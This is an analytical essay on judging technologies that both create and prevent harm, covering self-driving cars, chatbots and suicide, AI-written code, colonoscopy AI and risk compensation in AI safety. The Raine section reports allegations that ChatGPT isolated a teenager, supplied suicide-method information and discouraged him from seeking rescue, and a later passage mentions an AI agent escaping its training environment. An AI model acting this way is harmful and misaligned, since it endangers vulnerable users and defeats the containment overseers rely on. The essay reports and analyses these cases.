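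The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel appointed by Germany's transport minister, valued mobility and denied that safety must always come before freedom. It held that people must keep the right to decide whether to drive when tired, and it was wary of cars that would refuse to start if the driver hadn't taken the required breaks. This is a reason against forcing a tired person to stop, but a much weaker reason to offer them steering assistance, since they can still drive by hand if the car withholds FSD.

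### The case for early deployment

The best-known argument for accepting imperfect automation comes from *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organization RAND, which modeled US road deaths under 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of them. In one, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect in 2040, and the cars save 580,000 lives.

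Early deployment does better partly because the cars start saving lives sooner and partly because they improve by driving more miles. It saved more lives in the long term in every scenario. Kalra still thought the right time was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", because a public backlash against one crash could stop the whole industry. (RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a self-driving company, and said that this had no influence on the work.)

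RAND stresses that the model does not predict how fast the technology will spread or improve. Users supply those assumptions, and the results depend on them. In practice, nobody could buy a self-driving car in 2020. Waymo later reported its large reduction in injury crashes with a fleet of taxis, which suggests that a company can improve the technology on public roads without first selling it to millions of people.

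A 10% advantage is also easy to lose. By the break-even ratio, people would cancel it by traveling only 11% more in such cars (1 / 0.9 = 1.11), whereas they could travel ten times as far in a car that is 90% safer before cancelling its advantage. It is hard to confirm a 10% advantage as well. The US has about one road death per 74 million miles, so a company would need more than 25 billion miles to be reasonably sure that a 10% lower death rate wasn't due to chance, which is nearly a hundred times the driverless mileage in Waymo's latest figures.

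The argument doesn't apply well to FSD as it works today, because a driver still has to supervise it. A fully self-driving car gets safer as it improves, but when a supervised system improves, its driver may pay less attention.

### Positive risk balance

The German commission proposed a test that a new system should pass before anyone uses it. Under its second rule, licensing is unjustifiable unless the system promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the commission called a positive balance of risks. If a system passes, risks that the technology can't yet avoid are no reason to reject it. The commission was mainly concerned with Levels 4 and 5, so applying the test to FSD extends it beyond its original purpose.

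*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains that people usually state the test as a lower death rate than comparable human-driven vehicles, though it could also cover injuries and property damage. Because this is a rate, assistance for the tired workers passes easily, even though total crashes rise. "A diminution in harm" could equally mean fewer total crashes, in which case the same system fails.

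In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Phil Koopman argues that automated cars shouldn't increase harm per capita by adding miles or drawing people away from safer public transport. A reader replied below the essay that new trips have value, and that a strictly enforced 40 mph limit on interstates would also prevent crashes, but society wouldn't and shouldn't accept it. This is a good defense of risks that travelers take themselves, but it is less convincing for risks to the people they might hit.

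### Koopman's objections to a single total

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept that positive risk balance is necessary but deny that it is enough. Their most important objection concerns risk transfer, where a system makes some people safer and others less safe. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, a net saving of 900 lives. A 2020 European Commission report recommends that no category of road user should face a greater risk than before, which would rule out such a vehicle.

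Koopman gives a more extreme example, in which automation cuts US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone still killed is a child on a marked crosswalk in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He expects the public to care far more about the children than about the 30,000 lives saved.

Negligence is a separate problem. Koopman and Widen write that saving 1,000 lives does not excuse a person for one homicide. A driver with a perfect 40-year record is still liable for running a red light while drunk, and they think the same standard should apply to software.

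A net reduction in harm also does not excuse a particular defect. NHTSA mostly uses recalls to deal with specific dangerous behavior, whatever a car's overall crash rate. For instance, Tesla had to recall cars whose software let them roll through stop signs.

A good total can also hide the harm one feature does if another feature's benefit outweighs it. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. If emergency braking reduces crashes from 100 to 60 and automated steering then raises them to 67, the package prevents 33 crashes even though the steering causes seven. This may have happened in practice. Koopman and Widen cite a 2023 analysis in which Goodall estimated that early users of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off, although their cars were still said to be much safer than the US average.

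### Replies

Koopman's school-crossing example is mainly a prediction about public opinion. The public can be wrong, but here people would have good reason to object. About 7,500 pedestrians of all ages died on US roads in 2022, so 10,000 child deaths would mean the roads had become far more dangerous for children.

Goodall's example is harder because if a regulator rejects the vehicle to protect 100 pedestrians, 1,000 car occupants die who could have lived. Those occupants also have a claim to protection, and today's distribution of risk has no special moral standing just because it came first. Whether a strict ban on risk transfer rules out a vehicle also depends on how finely the regulator divides people into groups, since with enough groups, one will almost always be worse off. Koopman's version allows for this by prohibiting only a "substantive" increase in risk.

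The objections about negligence and defects are compatible with judging a car by its total effect on deaths. A regulator can allow a car because it saves lives, while a court makes the company pay for a death its negligence caused. A defective car should usually be compared with the same car after a repair. Koopman and Widen imagine a world in which pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death involves an automated car rolling through a stop sign. The company should fix the software. If it couldn't, banning the cars would bring back the deaths they had prevented.

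### One city, three rules

Suppose a city has 1,000 road injuries a year, 900 to people in cars and 100 to pedestrians. It can choose one of three automated driving systems, which differ in how fast they drive near pedestrians.

| | Car occupants injured | Pedestrians injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Fast | 700 | 130 | 830 |
| Moderate | 740 | 105 | 845 |
| Cautious | 800 | 95 | 895 |

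A regulator who looks only at the total will choose the fast system, which prevents 170 injuries. If no group's injuries may rise by more than 10%, the fast system fails because pedestrian injuries go up by 30%, and the moderate system becomes the best choice. If no group may be worse off at all, only the cautious system is acceptable.

Choosing the moderate system over the fast one spares 25 pedestrians, but 40 more occupants get hurt. That is worthwhile if an injury to a pedestrian counts at least 1.6 times as much as one to an occupant. Going from moderate to cautious spares only 10 more pedestrians while 60 more occupants get hurt, so an injury to a pedestrian would have to count at least six times as much. Koopman opposes such weights because they let one group's safety override another's. But any limit implies some weight, and it is better to know it. In this city, the 10% limit seems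 defensible, and the strict rule seems to cause too much harm for what it prevents.

The answer also depends on whether the groups contain the same people. If everybody in the city drives and walks equally often, the fast system lowers each person's overall risk by 17%. If the pedestrians are mostly people who can't afford a car, they get the extra danger and little of the benefit. The German commission made a similar distinction when it considered programming cars to minimize the number of victims in a crash. It compared such programming to vaccination and thought it could be justified if it reduced every road user's risk equally. Otherwise, the commission ruled out setting victims against one another and held that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who aren't involved.

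### Offsetting a risk one has imposed

Even the cautious system will injure some pedestrians who would have been safe without it, while it protects others. Philosophers have discussed this problem in the case of people who emit greenhouse gases and pay to remove the same amount. Barry and Cullity (2021) argue that an action that imposes too much risk can become permissible in some cases, but not in others, if a second action reduces risk by as much.

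Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, explain the difference with a lottery that will harm one person. Someone who shakes the bag before the draw will probably change who gets harmed, but nobody's chance of harm goes up. They also imagine two people whose motorboats release poison into a river. Meg runs a machine that removes as much poison from the same river as her boat adds, so the people downstream are in no more danger than before. Greg runs his machine in a different river, so he makes one population safer and another less safe, and it is unclear how he could justify this to those he endangers.

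The fast system resembles Greg's boat if pedestrians and car owners are different people. The cautious system resembles Meg's if the pedestrians share the lower risk, even though it changes which of them get hurt. For a worker who would otherwise have slept safely at work, the unmonitored assistance is like a machine in the right river that removes only 60% of the poison.

Timing matters too. The philosopher Orri Stefánsson objects that the people harmed by emissions are not the people helped by offsets. Barry and Cullity concede that offsets often take effect later than the emissions, but they think the delay can be too small to matter. They estimate that offsetting a lifetime's emissions a year late reduces the expected harm from about six months of lost life to about four hours. A company that released cars more dangerous than human drivers, in the hope of saving lives decades later, couldn't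 use this reply, because the people it endangered first might never benefit.

The hardest case for this approach is a system that enables some dangerous trips but offsets them by protecting people who would have driven tired anyway. In climate terms, that is closer to paying other people not to emit than to removing emissions. Barry and Cullity think paying others not to emit usually doesn't justify one's own emissions. Berkey (2024), in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, doubts that this distinction matters so much. A pedestrian's position gives his doubts some support. Someone crossing the road at one in the morning is in equal danger from every sleepy driver, and if there are fewer crashes overall, it makes little difference to them which drivers the system put on the road and which it made safer.

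## Chatbots, coding tools and medical AI

Other kinds of AI also reduce dangers that they may have helped create. A chatbot can refer a suicidal person to a crisis line after months of conversations that drew them away from their family. An AI coding tool can find security flaws in code that AI wrote. Software that points out growths during a colonoscopy can catch ones that a doctor misses, but the doctor may miss more after getting used to it.

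| | How the system may enable the danger | What people count as a save | What is missing | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and suicide | It replaces contact with people or assists someone at risk | A referral to a crisis line, or a user's report that the chatbot helped | What the same people would have done without it | Counts for suicide, trials for milder outcomes |
| Coding tools | People produce more code, some of it flawed | A flaw found | Dangerous flaws left in working software, with and without AI | Counts |
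| Colonoscopy | Doctors may detect less on their own | A growth found with AI | How well the same doctors would do if they had never used AI | Trials of single examinations, and a before-and-after study |

Colonoscopy is the only one of the three with evidence close to a net effect, and that evidence is disputed.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using OpenAI's ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, and his parents sued the company that August. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family, gave him information about suicide methods and helped him plan his death. It also alleges that he once wrote that he wanted someone to find out and try to stop him, and that ChatGPT discouraged him from letting that happen. If so, ChatGPT hindered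 a possible rescue by people who knew him.

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. Insurance Journal reports that the company's lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". They denied that it caused his death and said he had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. He had also written that people he turned to for help ignored him. According to Tuquero (2025), OpenAI added that he broke its terms, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

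The hundred referrals correspond to counted saves, although a referral is only an attempt at a rescue. Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* gives a different figure, from the Washington Post, of 74 warnings against suicide. The Post's data came from the family's lawyers, as Currier (2025) notes in a blog post quoting the article. Both figures may be right, since advice to talk to a relative could count as a referral to a trusted person without being a warning against suicide.

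Fortune (2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. A reply urging him to call a crisis line would probably count toward the 1,275, so that total is less damning than it sounds. The 377 flagged messages are more useful because the number of referrals can be compared with them. If each referral answered a different flagged message, roughly a quarter of those messages got one.

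None of these numbers shows whether a referral changed what he did next. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that works on children's online safety, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline while continuing the conversation "doesn't interrupt harmful engagement and overdependence". *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), a small study of much milder warnings, gives some reason to take this seriously. In the study, 45 frequent chatbot users were given a browser tool that flagged problems such as flattery and overconfidence in chatbot replies. After two weeks, nearly all reported being more aware of the risks, but their behavior did not necessarily change noticeably. The warnings were not crisis advice, so the study can't show how a suicidal teenager would respond.

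OpenAI's and the family's accounts also imply different baselines. If Adam was already in great danger before he used ChatGPT, he resembles the worker who would have driven home exhausted in any car, and an effective referral could only have helped. If ChatGPT replaced people who would have noticed and intervened, he resembles the worker who would otherwise have slept safely at work. Both accounts could be partly true, since a person with a long history of suicidal thoughts may depend heavily on the people around him.

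The complaint also alleges that Adam's exposure grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and that OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of "disallowed content" in February 2025. The timing doesn't prove that the removal caused the increase, because a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have written more anyway. But OpenAI has acknowledged that some safeguards might not work in longer conversations, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Heavy use would then increase exposure and weaken the protection at the same time, whereas in the example of the tired workers, the risk per drive stayed at 0.4% however many people drove.

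The court has not decided any of this. Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) covers a petition to handle the Raine suit together with other ChatGPT cases. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a judge granted the petition for 12 suits and put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned. In August, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) lists 33 coordinated suits as of December 1, 2026. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers expect at least 50 suits and that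 the litigation could last years.

OpenAI has given the court the chat transcripts, which should clarify what ChatGPT's replies contained and how often they included a referral. The transcripts can't show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT. Laura Reiley, whose 29-year-old daughter Sophie Rottenberg also confided in ChatGPT before her death, told WKBW that "the thing that we won't and can't know" is whether her daughter would otherwise have been more inclined to confide in a person.

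### Do companion chatbots prevent suicide?

Other users credit chatbots with saving them. For *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, an AI companion app. Thirty of them, or 3%, reported, without being asked directly, that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide or acting on such thoughts.

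Those reports deserve some weight, since the students know things about their own crises that logs don't record. But the survey had no comparison group, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the 30 would have recovered anyway or turned to a friend. It also reached only people who were alive and still using the app, so it could find people the chatbot had saved but would probably miss those it had harmed most. The survey also dates from 2021, when Replika was much simpler than current chatbots.

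Researchers have since run controlled experiments, though on outcomes less severe than suicide. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) reports that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. This is good evidence of short-term relief. It also suggests why displacement is plausible, since people who get as much comfort from a chatbot as from a friend may have less reason to call the friend.

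In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant a type of chatbot (text or one of two voice styles) and a type of conversation. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Everyone had a chatbot, so the study couldn't measure the effect of having one.

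The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a chatbot built for treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. About half were given a chatbot called Therabot, and the rest were put on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms had improved more in the Therabot group. This is a net effect, because any changes Therabot caused in participants' other relationships would also have affected their symptoms. But the trial excluded people who were actively suicidal, and staff watched the conversations and stepped in when needed, so the result can't be carried over to a teenager using a general-purpose chatbot alone at night.

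A trial that measured suicides directly would need an enormous number of participants, because suicide is rare even among people who think about it. But OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which Tuquero converts to about 1.2 million people a week. With so many people at risk, ChatGPT could save hundreds of lives and contribute to hundreds of deaths in the same year. Collecting stories of either kind would not show which number was larger.

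### Flaws that AI writes and flaws that AI finds

Software flaws are easier to count than prevented suicides. A security flaw is a mistake that lets an attacker do something the program should not allow, such as read other customers' records. AI can add flaws by writing faulty code and by helping people write more code than they can check.

For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, the security company Veracode gave more than 100 language models 80 coding tasks that a programmer could complete either safely or unsafely. In 45% of cases, the model's code contained a known type of security flaw. These tasks make such flaws likely, so 45% is not the rate for ordinary code. The report also lacks the most important comparison, because Veracode didn't give the same tasks to human programmers.

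CodeRabbit (2025) did make that comparison in its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report*. It examined 470 proposed changes to open-source projects and found that those written with AI had an average of 10.8 issues, about 1.7 times the 6.5 in those written by people alone. Most of the issues were not security flaws, and people may give AI different kinds of work than they do themselves. CodeRabbit also sells AI code review, so it profits if customers think AI code needs more review. Both reports describe 2025 models, and newer ones may write safer code.

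An older experiment, described in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry and colleagues, 2023), looked at the programmers themselves. It asked 47 people to complete security-related tasks, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe their code was secure. This is more worrying than ordinary risk compensation, in which people at least have some extra protection to offset the risks they take.

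Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month, containing 10 serious security flaws. With AI, it makes 200 changes, each with 1.7 times as many flaws on average, so the total rises to 34. (The 1.7 is CodeRabbit's figure for issues of all kinds, and the other numbers are invented.) An AI reviewer then catches 20 of the flaws before release and logs them as saves, but 14 still reach customers, up from 10 without AI. The reviewer would have to catch 24 of the 34, or about 71%, to keep that number at 10.

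Using the AI reviewer on code written by people would be better for security. If it caught the same share of flaws, only about 4 of the original 10 would reach customers. The team would give up the extra code, which may be worth more to it than the added security. But the team shouldn't credit the AI that writes its code with preventing the flaws that the AI reviewer catches, since it could use the reviewer without having AI write the code.

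Many of the flaws that AI finds are in code that AI didn't write. Much of the world's software is older than AI coding tools, and finding an old flaw in it is more like rescuing someone who was already in danger. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. Through Project Glasswing, it has also given selected organizations access to a restricted model to secure their software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the total were marked as fixed.

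That percentage will probably rise, because maintainers need time to check reports and write repairs, and a ledger may not show their latest work. Still, finding a flaw protects no one until maintainers repair it and users install the repair, and the repair prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have used the flaw. Finding flaws can also add to the danger if attackers can find the same ones with similar tools while thousands of reports go unanswered.

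To measure the net effect, researchers would need to know how many exploitable flaws remain in the software people use, weighted by how much damage they would do, and how many there would have been without AI. Reports of flaws can't provide that, because a rise in reports could mean that software is getting more dangerous, that people are searching harder, or both.

### Colonoscopy and the eroding baseline

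In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, some of which would otherwise become cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Randomized trials of AI-assisted colonoscopy have generally favored AI. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection* (Soleymanjahi et al., 2024) combined 44 trials and found an adenoma detection rate of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Many adenomas never become dangerous, so finding one does not always prevent a cancer. Even so, this evidence of what AI adds to a single examination is far better than any available for chatbots and suicide or for coding tools.

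In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how doctors perform without AI after working with it. Four centers in Poland introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then did some colonoscopies with it and some without, depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

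| | Examinations | Examinations with an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it.

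An evaluator who only had data from after the AI was introduced would compare the last two rows and conclude that AI finds adenomas in 29 more patients per thousand. Compared with the first row, AI-assisted doctors found them in 31 fewer. Either difference on its own could be due to chance, but they show how the same result can look like a gain or a loss depending on the baseline. If unassisted detection had fallen to 15%, the evaluator would have credited the AI with 103 extra patients per thousand, even though doctors using it were finding no more than before.

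The baseline erodes when people who rely on an AI system get worse at working without it. The gap between their assisted and unassisted performance grows, and so does the number of harms the system is counted as preventing. The unassisted risk in the net-benefit formula must therefore be the risk for people who never had the system. An evaluator who measures it in people who have come to rely on the system will count some of their loss of skill as a benefit.

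Randomized trials can have the same problem. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, pointed out that regular use of AI may already have affected doctors in earlier trials, which would have lowered detection in the group examined without AI. Randomizing each examination can't correct this because the change in behavior comes before the randomization. For the same reason, randomizing each trip can't reveal who set out because of FSD.

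The effect on patients also depends on how often AI is available. Suppose AI adds 8 percentage points to whatever a doctor detects alone, as in the combined trials, but regular use lowers unassisted detection by 6, as in Poland. Detection is then 2 points higher than before in examinations with AI and 6 points lower in those without it. A clinic would need to use AI in more than three-quarters of its examinations to raise its overall detection rate. In Poland, AI added only about 3 points, and the centers used it for about half of their examinations. After they introduced AI, detection across all examinations was 24.0%, down from 28.4%.

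That last comparison would be a net effect if nothing else had changed. But Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 after it. Busier doctors may have been more tired or spent less time on each patient, which would lower detection even if their skills were intact. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose their skills within three months.

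Osmani's objection about workload is strong. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of a near doubling in examinations, and the researchers had no group of centers that got busier without getting AI. The study is therefore good evidence that detection fell but weaker evidence that AI was the reason. His second point weakens the broader concern less, because doctors could search less carefully after three months without having lost any skill. They may have got used to a system that points things out. That would be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill, but the result is the same for a patient whose doctor works without AI that day.

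### When help narrows the search

People can also do worse while they are using the AI. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) develops a theory of this for engineers who use AI to list the ways a machine could hurt someone. An engineer who reads the AI's list first may think only of similar hazards, spend most of the time checking what is already there, and doubt any hazard the AI left out. Managers may also allow less time because the first draft took minutes. In Siddique's model these effects multiply, so several modest ones can combine into a large loss.

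Say a robot has 100 hazards, of which an engineer working alone would find 70 and the AI finds 50, and whether one finds a hazard doesn't affect the other's chance of finding it. If each of Siddique's four effects cuts the engineer's remaining ability by 20%, the engineer's detection rate falls from 70% to about 29%, and together they find about 64 hazards. The AI's log would list 50 hazards found, but the robot would go on sale with about six more undetected than if the engineer had worked alone. If the engineer had made a full list before seeing the AI's, the two would have found 85.

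The 80% figure is invented, and Siddique's paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how large these effects are in practice. It cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond its abilities. A similar loss in identifying hazards would be harder to detect than in colonoscopy, because nobody has a complete list of hazards to check against until the machine is in use and people start getting hurt.

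## Safety measures that permit riskier AI development

AI companies can also respond to better safeguards by taking more risk. A company that gets better at controlling its models may release a more powerful model, or release one sooner, than it otherwise would have. The safeguards may work as intended and still leave people in more danger, including many who never use the product.

### The climber and the chalk

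Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, take this worry to its limit. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, but she will still fall, and from a height that could kill her instead of breaking a few bones. Giving her the chalk would be irresponsible. Their argument that the same holds for AI has four premises:

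1. Certain failure: AI will at some point have a serious safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. Getting worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: we expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. Common decency: if we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't do it.

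If all four premises are true, we shouldn't provide safety measures. Premises 2 and 3 concern averages, so they can be true even though some high falls do little harm and some low ones do a lot. The argument doesn't count against most ordinary precautions, because locking your door, for example, doesn't make burglars more dangerous. Cappelen and his coauthors present it as a puzzle, in which anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to decide which premise is false.

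### Which premise to give up

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve faster than danger grows, a possibility optimists cite to deny that failure is certain. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment, such as a regulator or an off switch. Safety also needs precision that destruction doesn't. They compare it to darts, where hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of the board can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board. Even if safety and danger stay balanced on average, danger will sometimes get ahead, and a brief lapse does more damage when the AI is more powerful.

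Other people accept that failure will come but want to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same obstacles apply, and that some damage, such as deaths, can't be undone. But they concede that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea, even though the climber will get higher and fall from higher up, because she can grab a handle as she falls. Many AI safeguards seem more like handles than chalk. For example, software that watches an AI agent and can shut it down may prevent some failures and limit the damage from others.

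Cappelen and colleagues use the term "holism" for replies based on more than the first failure, such as that people might learn from a bad failure or that the benefits of AI might outweigh even a catastrophe. They think gambling on the benefits is reckless, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

Cappelen and colleagues' best example for holism is a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will be the larger one on the town, but you should obviously still save the village. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but point out that an AI catastrophe isn't certain in the way the later attacks are. They add that AI may attract more money if it looks safe, which could bring the catastrophe forward.

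They treat holism as a challenge to the third premise, but the terrorist example seems to count against the second. Saving the village makes the first attack bigger, as the third premise would predict, but it doesn't make the world worse.

The argument depends most on its second premise, that an early failure would stop people from going on to a worse one. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one would kill all 8 billion. If the early failure would end dangerous AI development for good, safeguards that prevented it would have to keep the chance of the later catastrophe below about 1 in 800,000 to reduce expected deaths. So the argument can hold even if the later catastrophe isn't certain. But if there were a 10% chance that people would carry on after the early failure and reach the catastrophe, safeguards would only have to keep the chance of catastrophe below about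 10%.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk, which here stands for a safety measure, is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. That would be a good answer if one person controlled all the safety measures. But a company whose AI has just failed has its own reasons to fix it and try again, whatever safety researchers withhold.

A recent case shows that a small failure can slow a company down. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped its closed training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause gives the second premise some support, but the company's statement suggests that its rivals kept going.

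### When more safety means more risk

The third premise is that safeguards lead to more powerful systems. *Notes on risk compensation* uses a simple economic model to work out when a lab would choose to respond that way, and when doing so would increase the total risk.

In the model, outsiders do an amount of safety work, S, and one lab then decides how capable a system to deploy, C. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The lab gets a value of C + k if all goes well and nothing if there is a catastrophe. Here k is how much better the lab thinks life without AI is than the catastrophe. To maximize

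(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

the lab chooses C = S − k, or deploys nothing if S is less than k.

The table takes k = 1 and adds a ceiling of 3, above which more capability would be of no use to the lab.

| Safety work (S) | Capability the lab chooses (C) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% |

In this model, when safety work doubles from 2 to 4, the lab triples its capability from 1 to 3, and catastrophe becomes more likely. If the lab had kept capability at 1, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would have risen from 61% to 78%. Total risk rises whenever capability grows by a larger factor than safety work. This resembles the break-even ratio for the tired workers, with capability in place of the number of drives.

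The lab could still report that its new system has a 47% chance of avoiding catastrophe, instead of the 22% it would have had with the old safety work. This comparison is correct for a fixed system, just as the 4.2 counted saves were correct for a fixed number of drives.

The result depends on how the lab values life without AI. If the lab considers it as bad as a catastrophe (k = 0), the chance of avoiding catastrophe stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does, until the lab reaches the ceiling. This is a full offset, as in Wilde's theory. If the lab considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe (k < 0), more safety work always helps. The troubling case is when the lab considers it better than a catastrophe (k > 0), which is also the most reasonable view.

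Once a lab has nothing to gain from more capability, further safety work only reduces risk. Aviation may have followed this path. Early safety improvements probably led to more crashes in total by making people willing to fly, since nobody would fly regularly in planes as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes. Later improvements greatly reduced the risk per flight.

A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* doubts that safety improvements would lead AI companies to take more risks, because the companies aren't holding back much. A company that already releases the most powerful system it can build can't respond by releasing a more powerful one. The post's author largely agrees about the present but thinks there is a good chance that companies will show more restraint as AI gets more dangerous. OpenAI's pause suggests this may have begun. If so, companies are now more likely to respond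 to safety improvements by taking more risks than they were a few years ago.

It matters which systems researchers make safer. *Notes on risk compensation* recommends doing more to protect the medium-capability systems that companies would deploy anyway than the powerful systems that companies withhold only out of fear.

Safety work from outside can also lead a lab to do less of its own. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which a firm cannot use the same resources for both speed and safety. A firm that gets safety research for free could move some of its own safety researchers to work on speed.

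### Competitors and cheaper safety

Competition gives a company another reason to use safety improvements to build more capable systems. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance, and four colleagues have modeled this as a tradeoff between safety and performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains their model with a hypothetical case in which researchers find a cheap way to make most AI systems safe, and every company learns it. A few years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before. In the model, this happens because each company uses the discovery to build a more powerful system at the old level of risk, to avoid losing to its rivals.

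Companies can't respond to a safety discovery by increasing performance if they are already at the performance boundary, where more performance would be too expensive at any level of safety. So the discovery helps most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already at the boundary. If companies are more careful, a small discovery may not reduce risk at all, while a large one takes them to the boundary and then reduces risk. Total risk can rise in the model, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely to hold in practice.

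In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that safety can backfire in more cases. In their model, two states race to use a new technology, such as an AI weapon. Each can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it has. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which measures the enmity between them.

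In one example, e is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If using the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, both states can hold back from it. If the risk is below about 17%, both always use it. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely, because two states that had been holding back would start using that version. The change is this abrupt partly because the states have only a few versions to choose from. Safety research is more likely to help between bitter enemies, because they may already be using their most dangerous technology.

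*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh with a similar result. Two firms share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance. They may race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high.

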